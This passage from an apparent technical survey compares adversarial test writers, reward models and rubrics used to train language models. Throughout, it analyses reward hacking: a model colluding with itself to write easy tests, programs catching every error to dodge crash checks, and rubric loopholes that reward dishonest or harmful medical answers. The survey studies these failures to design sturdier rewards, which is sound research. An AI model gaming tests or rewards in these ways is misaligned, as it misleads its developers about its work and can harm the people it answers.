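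Across the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, training raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 points and the accuracy of programs by 5.3. Accuracy when using 16 generated tests to choose among 16 programs rose by 9.0 points. CURE isn't a game in RLAC's sense, because its code-writing role gets no reward for passing the generated tests.

### When one model plays both roles

If one model writes both the code and the tests, and its code earns reward by passing those tests, the model has an incentive to make them easy. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call this self-collusion. A model that can read the program while writing the tests can choose tests the program is sure to pass. It loses some reward as a tester but gains it back as a programmer. Developers can prevent this by hiding the program during test writing, but the tests then become generic and miss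 bugs specific to that program.

Code-A1's own rewards make the incentive easy to see. Let $P$ be the share of new tests that the program passes, and $V$ the share of tests that are valid. At the start of training, the code reward and the test reward are

$$R_C = P \qquad\qquad R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P)$$

and their sum is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}P$. A single model that maximised this sum would write valid tests that its program always passes. The problem arises because the test reward also covers validity, which reduces the weight on making programs fail. Dropping the validity term would make the game zero-sum and remove the incentive, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment this made training unstable and nearly halved the measured quality of the tests.

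The argument is less conclusive for a model trained with GRPO, which compares each set of tests only with other sets of tests. A weak set gets a lower score and no credit for the program's reward. Collusion would have to happen less directly, for example through comments in the program that lead the same model to write easy tests. Wang and colleagues argue that collusion would happen but don't measure it, because they ran their single-model baseline only with the program hidden.

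Code-A1 splits writing programs and writing tests between two models that start from the same weights and train with opposite aims. The test writer reads each program and writes five tests. The system discards duplicates and any inputs that crash the reference solution. If a test's expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test, but the test writer loses credit for validity.

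The other main component is a store of past failures, which Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. For each question, it holds the tests that earlier programs failed. A counter for each test goes up when a program fails it and down when a program passes, and the system deletes the test when the counter reaches zero. If $H$ is the share of stored tests that the current program passes, the rewards become

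$$R_C = \frac{H + P}{2} \qquad\qquad R_T = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{H - P + 1}{2}$$

A program that passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones gets a reward of 0.5. If four of the five new tests are valid, the test writer gets 0.7. The code writer therefore loses reward if it brings back an old bug, and the test writer gains reward by writing tests harder than the stored ones.

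| Average over three coding benchmarks | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Dataset's own tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model, program hidden | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but its lead over training on the dataset's tests was only 0.35 to 1.01 points. Wang and colleagues describe those tests as human-annotated, but the questions come from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so the tests may not be human work.

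They also removed parts of the system at the smallest size. Without the store of failures, the average fell to 55.78. That is a sizeable drop, since each question came up only about three times during training and the store could help on only two of those occasions. Hiding the program from the test writer lowered the average to 55.00, below the single-model baseline of 55.88. In this experiment, then, separating the models helped only when the test writer could read the program, for the same reason that RLAC's critic has to see the answer. When the test writer no longer had to predict outputs, the average fell only to 56.59, which fits ATGen's evidence that the prediction isn't essential for training the code writer.

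One of Code-A1's examples shows the value of adversarial tests better than the blank canvas does. The task is to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. The generated program passed the dataset's eight tests and the untrained test writer's eight, but it could report the same triplet twice. One of those tests was a list of four zeros with a target of zero. The program searches inwards from both ends, so with four zeros the search ends after the first triplet. A fifth zero would have exposed the bug. After training, the test writer produced inputs such as −2 followed by four 1s, on which the program returns the triplet (−2, 1, 1) twice.

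### Crashes instead of correct answers

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) judges adversarial tests by whether they make programs crash or run out of time, without using a reference program or expected outputs. For each problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs, using a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) for each role. A test is good if some programs fail it and others don't, and bad if none fail. If every program fails, ACE discards the test because the input may be invalid. ACE then trains the test writer on these labels.

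The code-writing role trains on its own best programs. This step does use ground truth, because the dataset's tests include correct outputs. A program must pass at least 80% of those tests and survive at least 30% of the adversarial inputs. The system ranks the programs that qualify by 0.6 times the share of tests passed plus 0.4 times the share of adversarial inputs survived, and keeps at most two of the 16.

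With Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests, from 25.6% to 35.8% on MBPP and from 32.4% to 37.5% on LiveCodeBench. Huang and colleagues also report that ACE mostly beats CURE's models, but this comparison is doubtful because they measured CURE's 7-billion-parameter model at 29.5% on MBPP, whereas CURE's own paper reports 70.2%. The prompts or the scoring must have differed greatly. In their ablation, replacing the trained adversary with random tests lowered the CodeContests score from 34.8% to 30.7%, which suggests that the adversary helps. However, they don't explain why the full system scores 34.8% in the ablation and 46.7% in the main results.

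Relying on crashes has three drawbacks, the most basic being that many bugs produce a wrong answer without a crash. No adversarial input in ACE would expose the blank canvas or the repeated triplet, and only the dataset's tests could catch them.

The survival rule is also poor at recognising invalid inputs. Suppose the problem specifies a list with at least one element, and the adversary submits an empty one that crashes 90% of programs. At least one program will survive in 81% of batches of 16, and the system will label the invalid input a good test. The system also discards valid inputs that crash all 16 programs, though these may be the most useful tests.

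Finally, a program can avoid crashing without being correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to wrap its code in instructions that catch every error and keep running. A program that does this and passes 80% of the dataset's tests scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. The system would rank this incorrect program above one that passes all the dataset's tests but crashes on 40% of the adversarial inputs, perhaps because they are invalid, and so scores 0.84.

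### Who decides that a failing test is fair

A test can fail because either the program or the test itself is wrong. Each of these systems needs a way to tell which, or the test writer could earn reward with invalid inputs or wrong expected outputs.

| System | Can the test writer read the program? | What earns the test writer reward | What earns the code writer reward | What decides that the test is fair |
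|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC | Yes | Output differs from the reference's | Output matches the reference's | Model-written reference that passed the dataset's tests |
| UTRL | No | Exposing faults in programs | Passing the generated tests | Reference program from the dataset |
| CURE | No | Rejecting wrong programs but no correct ones | Passing the dataset's tests | Sampled programs that pass all the dataset's tests |
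| ATGen | Yes | Correct output, failing program, correct format | Nothing (not trained) | Reference program |
| Code-A1 | Yes | Valid tests that are harder than stored ones | Passing new and stored tests | Reference program |
| ACE | No | Crashing some programs but not all | Passing the dataset's tests and not crashing | Survival of at least one sampled program |

Every system in the table still depends on a trusted program or trusted tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make this point about UTRL and CURE in their survey, *LLM-Based Test Generation*. They note that training without reference code can still involve reference supervision, since CURE's trusted tests replace the reference program used in other systems. ACE also needs a reference to choose its training programs, though not for its adversarial tests.

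A reference program is the strongest of these judges because it can give a definite answer for almost any valid input. But it also enforces choices the problem never specified. In the triplet task, Code-A1's tests compare the program's whole output with the expected list, including the order of the triplets, which the question leaves open. A correct program that lists them in a different order would fail any test with two or more triplets, and an adversarial test writer would earn reward for producing such tests. In a similar example from Liang and colleagues, a test of a sorting function rejects a legitimate program because the program orders tied items differently.

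CURE's rule is more tolerant in principle, because a test earns a positive reward only if it accepts every sampled program that passed the trusted tests. If two of those programs return the triplets in different orders, a test that requires one order rejects one of them and loses the reward. This protection depends on the sample containing both kinds of program and on the quality of the trusted tests. If the trusted tests miss a bug, the system labels a buggy program correct and penalises the generated tests that expose the bug.

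A developer with reference solutions could combine the two approaches by running each proposed input on several references from different models. If the references disagree, either at least one is wrong or the problem allows more than one answer, and in both cases the system should discard the test. This adds little computation, but it would not catch a misunderstanding that all the references share.

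## Reward models and rubrics that stay fixed during training

The test writers in the coding systems keep producing new tests as the generator changes. The main alternative is a reward model or written rubric that the developer sets before training and does not change. Either is simpler to run than a critic that keeps training, but the generator has the whole run to find errors in the reward.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

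Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual way to train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, which uses a 1952 formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(s,a)$ is the score for answer $a$ to prompt $s$, the predicted probability that people prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$ is

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a^+)}}{e^{r(s,a^+)} + e^{r(s,a^-)}}$$

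Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(s,a^-)-r(s,a^+)}\right)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is 2.7 times as large.

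Preference labels don't record why people chose an answer. Suppose people choose the more detailed of two biographies 73% of the time, and the reward model picks up no other pattern. The best fit then scores the more detailed text higher by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about one point. A generator can gain that point by adding detail, whether true or invented.

Newer reward models are better, but they still make many mistakes. In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The leading model in 2025, from Skywork, averaged 84.1% with only 8 billion parameters, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge (79.5%). It picked the accurate answer for 84.6% of factual prompts but scored only 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. The benchmark leader is also not always the best choice for training. Malik and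 colleagues found that training results could be much worse when the reward model and the generator came from different model families.

### Why too much optimisation lowers quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before true quality falls. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

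They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed these curves, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

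Both rise to a peak and then fall. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy chooses among about 150 answers. It drops to 0.75 when the proxy chooses among about 22,000, although the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

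Larger proxy reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Penalizing the language model for drifting from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that starting point.

Part of the explanation is that selecting answers with high proxy scores favours answers the proxy overrates. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. But such errors alone would never make true quality fall, so Gao and colleagues infer that there is also another cause. A likely one is that heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

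DPO omits the separate reward model but still has the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type training, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. RLAC also uses DPO, but it collects new verdicts every round.

More preference data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons:

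$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the most the data can support is picking the best of them. The expected best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution grows only as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Ignoring the constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion comparisons to double the limit.

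Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $M$ itself 57.1%. The results are therefore stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers used best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples instead of training a generator.

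The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing which answers are good. A critic that looks for mistakes in the generator's latest answers breaks this assumption, so the limit doesn't apply to RLAC. These experiments don't test whether such a critic gets more from each check in practice.

### Training on a written rubric

A rubric breaks the reward into criteria that people can read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Both models could see a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers assigned a weight to each label.

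One question is about a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis who needs sodium bicarbonate. The standard formula gives a total of 780 mEq, but in the reference answer the patient should get only about 150 mEq in the first four hours, because rapid correction is dangerous.

| Criterion, shortened | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
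| Explains why the first correction is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't ignore the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, so a weighted average gives a high reward to an answer that could harm the patient. Implicit aggregation, where the judge gives one score for the whole rubric, worked better overall.

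The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A smaller experiment on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, helps separate the rubric's effect from that of the reference answer. Each reward in this table is a single score from the judge.

| What the judge sees besides the answer | HealthBench score |
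|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric alone or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. The model's rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, as long as the model had seen a reference answer.

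The weights mattered less than the range of criteria. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, perhaps because models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the measured gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. The best rubric method also improved on direct scoring by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where learning a judge's preferences helps little.

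### What a fixed rubric leaves out

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how a fixed rubric can fail. The first rubric omits a criterion. It checks only the name of France's capital, so an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The second rubric has an underspecified criterion. It requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what a correct definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

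A critic that takes the answer as input can directly flag the claim about Asia. The underspecified definition is harder for RLAC too, because its validator would need a definition of convergence.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training on a rubric with such gaps can make a model worse overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria, so its errors in applying the criteria were a fairly small part of the problem. When the panel compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% if it did not.

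In ratings made without the rubric on seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This may be because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on independently checked facts. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead. The link between the rubric's balance and these changes is a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with differently balanced rubrics.

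A better judge reduced the drop in overall quality but didn't prevent it. Quality fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini supplied the medical reward and by 0.95 points when GPT-OSS-120B did. In 36% of the cases where the judges wrongly gave credit, the criterion contained several requirements and the answer met only some of them, which suggests that each criterion should contain only one requirement.

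### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the system in *Rubric Armor*, looks for these gaps before training starts. One round works as follows:

1. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task. It also names the defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the defect is real and serious.
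4. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The verifier checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. Each criterion must contain a single requirement and all the facts needed to check it. This rule also reduces the partial-credit errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

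RubricArmor's adversary looks for a bad answer that passes a given rubric, while RLAC's critic looks for a criterion that a given answer fails.

Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often the better of two answers scored higher, averaged over nine test sets. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the rubric was made | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
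| Written directly from the question | 70.11% |
| ChasingTail, the best other method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor, defects described without an example answer | 71.69% |
| RubricArmor, example answers without deliberate defects | 72.80% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The two reduced versions gained 1.58 and 2.69 points over direct writing, while the full system gained 6.98. A list of suspected weaknesses is evidently much less useful than an answer that demonstrates one, perhaps because some suspected weaknesses aren't real. The improvement also didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one of the three benchmarks rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

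The gain varied with the model writing the rubrics. On the same benchmark, it was 11.5 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 0.9 for GLM-5.1, which started at 85.4%.

Better rubrics also produced better generators. Yang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 2,000 real user prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows win rates on the helpfulness test AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

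| Generator | Untrained | Direct rubric | Best other method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.62 | 18.18 | 22.84 | 24.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.93 | 30.24 | 32.38 | 33.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.15 | 42.43 |

The lead over the best alternative was small, and close to zero for the strongest model. ChasingTail won the two remaining comparisons, both on the 7B model without a correction for length or style, which suggests that RubricArmor's rubrics depend less on rewarding long or heavily formatted answers than ChasingTail's do. The evaluation judge, GPT-4.1, is from the same model family as the training verifier, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

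In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) attack draft rubrics in a similar way, but also remove misleading criteria. They collect answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and delete any criterion that the weaker model's answers pass noticeably more often. Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.5% better on HealthBench when trained on the resulting rubrics than when trained on rubrics from the strongest alternative generator. However, if the stronger model has a bad habit that the weaker one lacks, such as padding its answers, this filter may delete the criterion that would have penalised that habit.

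Hardening a rubric before training works only to the extent that the attacker finds the same exploits the generator would find later. RubricArmor's attacker gets a few attempts per prompt, while a training run samples tens of thousands of answers and reinforces whatever scores well.

### Rubrics that reward dishonest answers

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on 169 questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, so an honest response has to explain that it cannot. One question asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such probability.

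A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect. One criterion gave full marks for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

Each question comes with a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if an attacker's answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer. They tested eleven rubric writers on 150 of the questions and also reported results for 45 hard ones, chosen because at least two of three reference models had failed them. They then repeated the hard questions with three of the writers, adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence.

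| Rubric writer | 150 questions | 45 hard questions | Hard questions, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | not tested |
| Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | not tested |

Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the hard questions, so a safe rubric was possible in every case. The instruction seemed to help, although only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. Whether a rubric was safe also depended heavily on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, 27 of the questions had both safe and exploitable rubrics.

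The absolute rates are uncertain because another language model judged whether each answer violated its certificate. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the exploited share was 33.3% when Opus 5 was the judge, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The figures are therefore better for comparing rubric writers than for estimating how often a real training run would go wrong.

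An adversarial critic could cause the same failure if it criticized the honest ivermectin answer for not giving a number and the validator accepted giving a number as a legitimate requirement.

### Learning to write rubrics from preferences

Rubric-ARM learns from human choices which criteria are useful. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of Qwen3-8B, a rubric generator and a judge, and first train both on example rubrics and judgements. They then alternate, training each model while the other stays frozen. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the answer marked as better in the preference data, so the two models cooperate. After this training, both can stay fixed while a separate generator trains against them.

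Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a rubric generator and a judge, averaged 74.8 on a collection of preference tests. An earlier system with the same two parts but no reinforcement learning scored 70.1, and an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles scored 58.9. Training the rubric generator before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the rubric generator's reward. A good rubric gets no reward if a weak judge misapplies it, so a better judge makes the reward less noisy.

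Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against Rubric-ARM raised the generator's average score on tests of instruction following and helpfulness from 46.8 to 55.4. Training it against RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length without this kind of learned rubric, raised the average to 52.3. Rubric-ARM judged 100 samples in 33.5 seconds, while the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds.

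Rubric-ARM's learned rubrics may not transfer well to other judges. When Yang and colleagues used its rubric generator with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the combination reached 68.46% on their nine test sets, below the 70.11% for rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote without special training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gemini is a different model and Rubric-ARM's own judge compares two answers, whereas this test scored each answer separately. The result still suggests that developers should use Rubric-ARM's generator and judge together.

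### What a fixed reward does better

Using fixed rubrics requires much less writing than using a critic, because the same rubric can grade every answer to a prompt throughout training. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 rubrics to grade 48,000 answers in each training run. A critic raising two objections to each answer would have had to write 96,000 objections. RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls to produce each rubric, but only once, and other developers can reuse the rubrics.

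A fixed rubric can require more checks than a critic. At about 4.7 criteria per answer, 48,000 answers need more than 220,000 judgements, compared with 96,000 for the critic. A judge can reduce the number of calls by marking all of an answer's criteria at once. A scalar reward model needs neither objections nor a separate judgement for each criterion, so it is usually the fastest choice when its score is good enough.

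Experiments with fixed rewards are also easier to reproduce. Another laboratory can rerun one with the same reward model or rubric file. Publishing only the prompt that produced the rubrics isn't enough, because Opus 4.8's rubrics varied so much between attempts. With a trained critic, the laboratory would also need the critic's checkpoints from throughout the run, because each round used a different one.

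People can inspect a rubric before training. A physician reading the ivermectin rubric could spot the rule about 0.0% and delete it. A scalar reward model has no such text to correct. RLAC leaves a readable record of objections, but most of it appears only after training has started.

A fixed reward also gives the generator a stable target. A score of 0.8 means the same at step 100 as at step 1,000, whereas in RLAC the generator's pass rate can fall because the critic has improved. With a fixed reward, only the generator learns, so training can't fall into the cycles that arise when two models keep adapting to each other.

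## Rubric writers and judges trained alongside the generator

No outside tool can check advice or essays, so a language model has to judge them, usually with a rubric. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 change the rubric, or the judge itself, as the generator improves, to avoid the gaps of a fixed rubric. The new risk is that, without an outside check like RLAC's, a model that sets its own standards can drift towards ones that have little to do with quality. The systems differ mainly in how they prevent this.

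### Four answers, four rubrics

Ding and colleagues' EvoRubrics trains a generator and a rubric generator together. Its training questions come from HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. For each question, the generator writes four answers and the rubric generator writes four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. The rubric generator is given only the question. That would weaken a worst-case objective, but EvoRubrics averages over criteria instead.

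DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as judge, then scores every answer on every rubric. The result is a four-by-four matrix in which $S_{ij}$ is the total points that answer $i$ collects on rubric $j$, divided by the rubric's total positive points. The generator's reward for answer $i$ is its average over the $N$ rubrics, which limits the damage one bad rubric can do:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{ij}$$

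The rubric generator's reward for rubric $j$ is an equally weighted average of four parts. Here $M$ is the number of answers, $\bar S_j$ is their average score on rubric $j$, and $R^*$ is the physicians' rubric for the same question.

| Part | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i (S_{ij}-\bar S_j)^2}$ | Scores that differ between answers |
| Diversity | average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\cos(e_k,e_l))$ over pairs of criteria | Criteria that cover different topics |
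| Alignment | $\tfrac{1}{10}\,\mathrm{similarity}(R_j,R^*)$ | Resemblance to the physicians' rubric |
| Constructiveness | $\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i \left[S(a_i',R^*)-S(a_i,R^*)\right]$ | Revisions that the physicians' rubric scores higher |

For diversity, a separate model turns each criterion into a vector $e_k$, and the formula measures how much the vectors differ in direction. For alignment, the judge rates the similarity of the two rubrics from 0 to 10. For constructiveness, the generator rewrites each answer $a_i$ given the new rubric, and the judge scores the revision $a_i'$ on the physicians' rubric. Both models then take a GRPO step before the next batch of questions.

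Alignment and constructiveness both depend on $R^*$, so the full system still needs an expert rubric for every training question, though it might make better use of each one.

### Rewarding spread instead of failure

EvoRubrics differs from a min-max game mainly in its discrimination reward. Suppose a parent writes only that their baby has a fever, and the generator gives four answers. For simplicity, each rubric has one criterion worth one point.

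| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Reward for failure | Reward for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the baby's temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks the baby's age | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Mentions the fever | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum critic earns the most reward by always requiring the temperature, which the parent never gave. No response can meet that criterion, so the generator learns nothing. A rubric generator rewarded for spread in the scores has no reason to use it, and would choose a criterion about the signs that need urgent care.

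The discrimination reward suits GRPO well because it favours exactly those criteria that can currently change the generator. Averaged over all four criteria, the answers score 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The temperature and fever criteria add the same amount to every answer's score, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's average.

The drawback of rewarding spread is that it gives no credit for exposing a mistake that every answer makes. Suppose all four answers fail to warn that a fever in a very young baby needs urgent care. A criterion requiring the warning has no spread, however dangerous the omission. The generator could learn little from these four answers under either kind of reward, since none includes the warning. But a zero-sum critic would keep the criterion and reward the first answer that met it. A rubric generator trained for spread might have dropped the criterion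 by then.

Spread also doesn't depend on which answers score higher. If the second criterion rewarded answers for leaving out the urgent signs, the scores would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the spread would still be 0.5. Alignment and constructiveness are supposed to rule out such reversals, but they don't always succeed. Ding and colleagues print a training rubric for a question about severe throat swelling. It deducts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor, and 6 points for giving clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. An answer that did both and also included everything the rubric rewards would score 19 out of 32, or 0.59, and removing the two useful passages would raise its score to 1.

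Another loophole is that the rubric generator could increase the spread of scores by changing the points alone. For example, a rubric with five positive criteria worth 1 point each and five negative ones worth −10 each can produce scores from 1 down to −10. Such a rubric would also dominate the generator's average over the four rubrics.

### What co-training gained

Ding and colleagues tested the models on the hard subset of HealthBench and on three benchmarks not used in training. RaR-Medicine is another set of medical questions, FollowBench tests whether an answer meets every stated constraint, and MT-Bench rates general conversation from 1 to 10. The HealthBench and RaR-Medicine scores are percentages of the points available.

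| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.48 | 56.04 | 47.76 | 7.82 |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 23.75 | 45.67 | 38.76 | 7.50 |
| Then fixed expert rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 32.50 | 6.04 |
| Then EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 53.92 | 7.74 |
| Then EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.00 | 41.70 | 34.47 | 6.55 |

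EvoRubrics beat the fixed expert rubrics by almost nine points on HealthBench Hard and reduced performance much less elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, the lead was only about four points (42.27 against 38.33). Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to know how much of either gap is noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences.

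Co-training can't explain the whole improvement, because the 4B model still did better with a frozen rubric generator than with the physicians' rubrics. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from rubrics written by a copy of itself. Averaging over four rubrics, which smooths the reward, may be just as important. Removing one or more of the system's four rewards gave scores between 29.14 and 34.45, all higher than with the fixed rubrics and lower than with the full system.

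Training with EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours for 500 steps, compared with 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues describe this as a 78% overhead, but each EvoRubrics step covered four questions instead of eight, so training took about 3.6 times as long per question.

The self-supervised version uses no expert rubrics. It drops the alignment reward and measures constructiveness by whether a revised answer scores higher on the same rubric that guided the revision. This still added about ten points on HealthBench Hard, but the model scored lower on the other three benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. It probably learned something specific to HealthBench-style questions, or to the judge, instead of improving at answering in general.

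The self-supervised reward is circular, which makes this result less surprising. Suppose a rubric asks for a closing wellness tip, and two of the four answers have one, so the spread in scores is 0.5. Every revision then adds a tip, which raises the average score by 0.5. The criterion scores high on both discrimination and constructiveness, even though no patient is better off.

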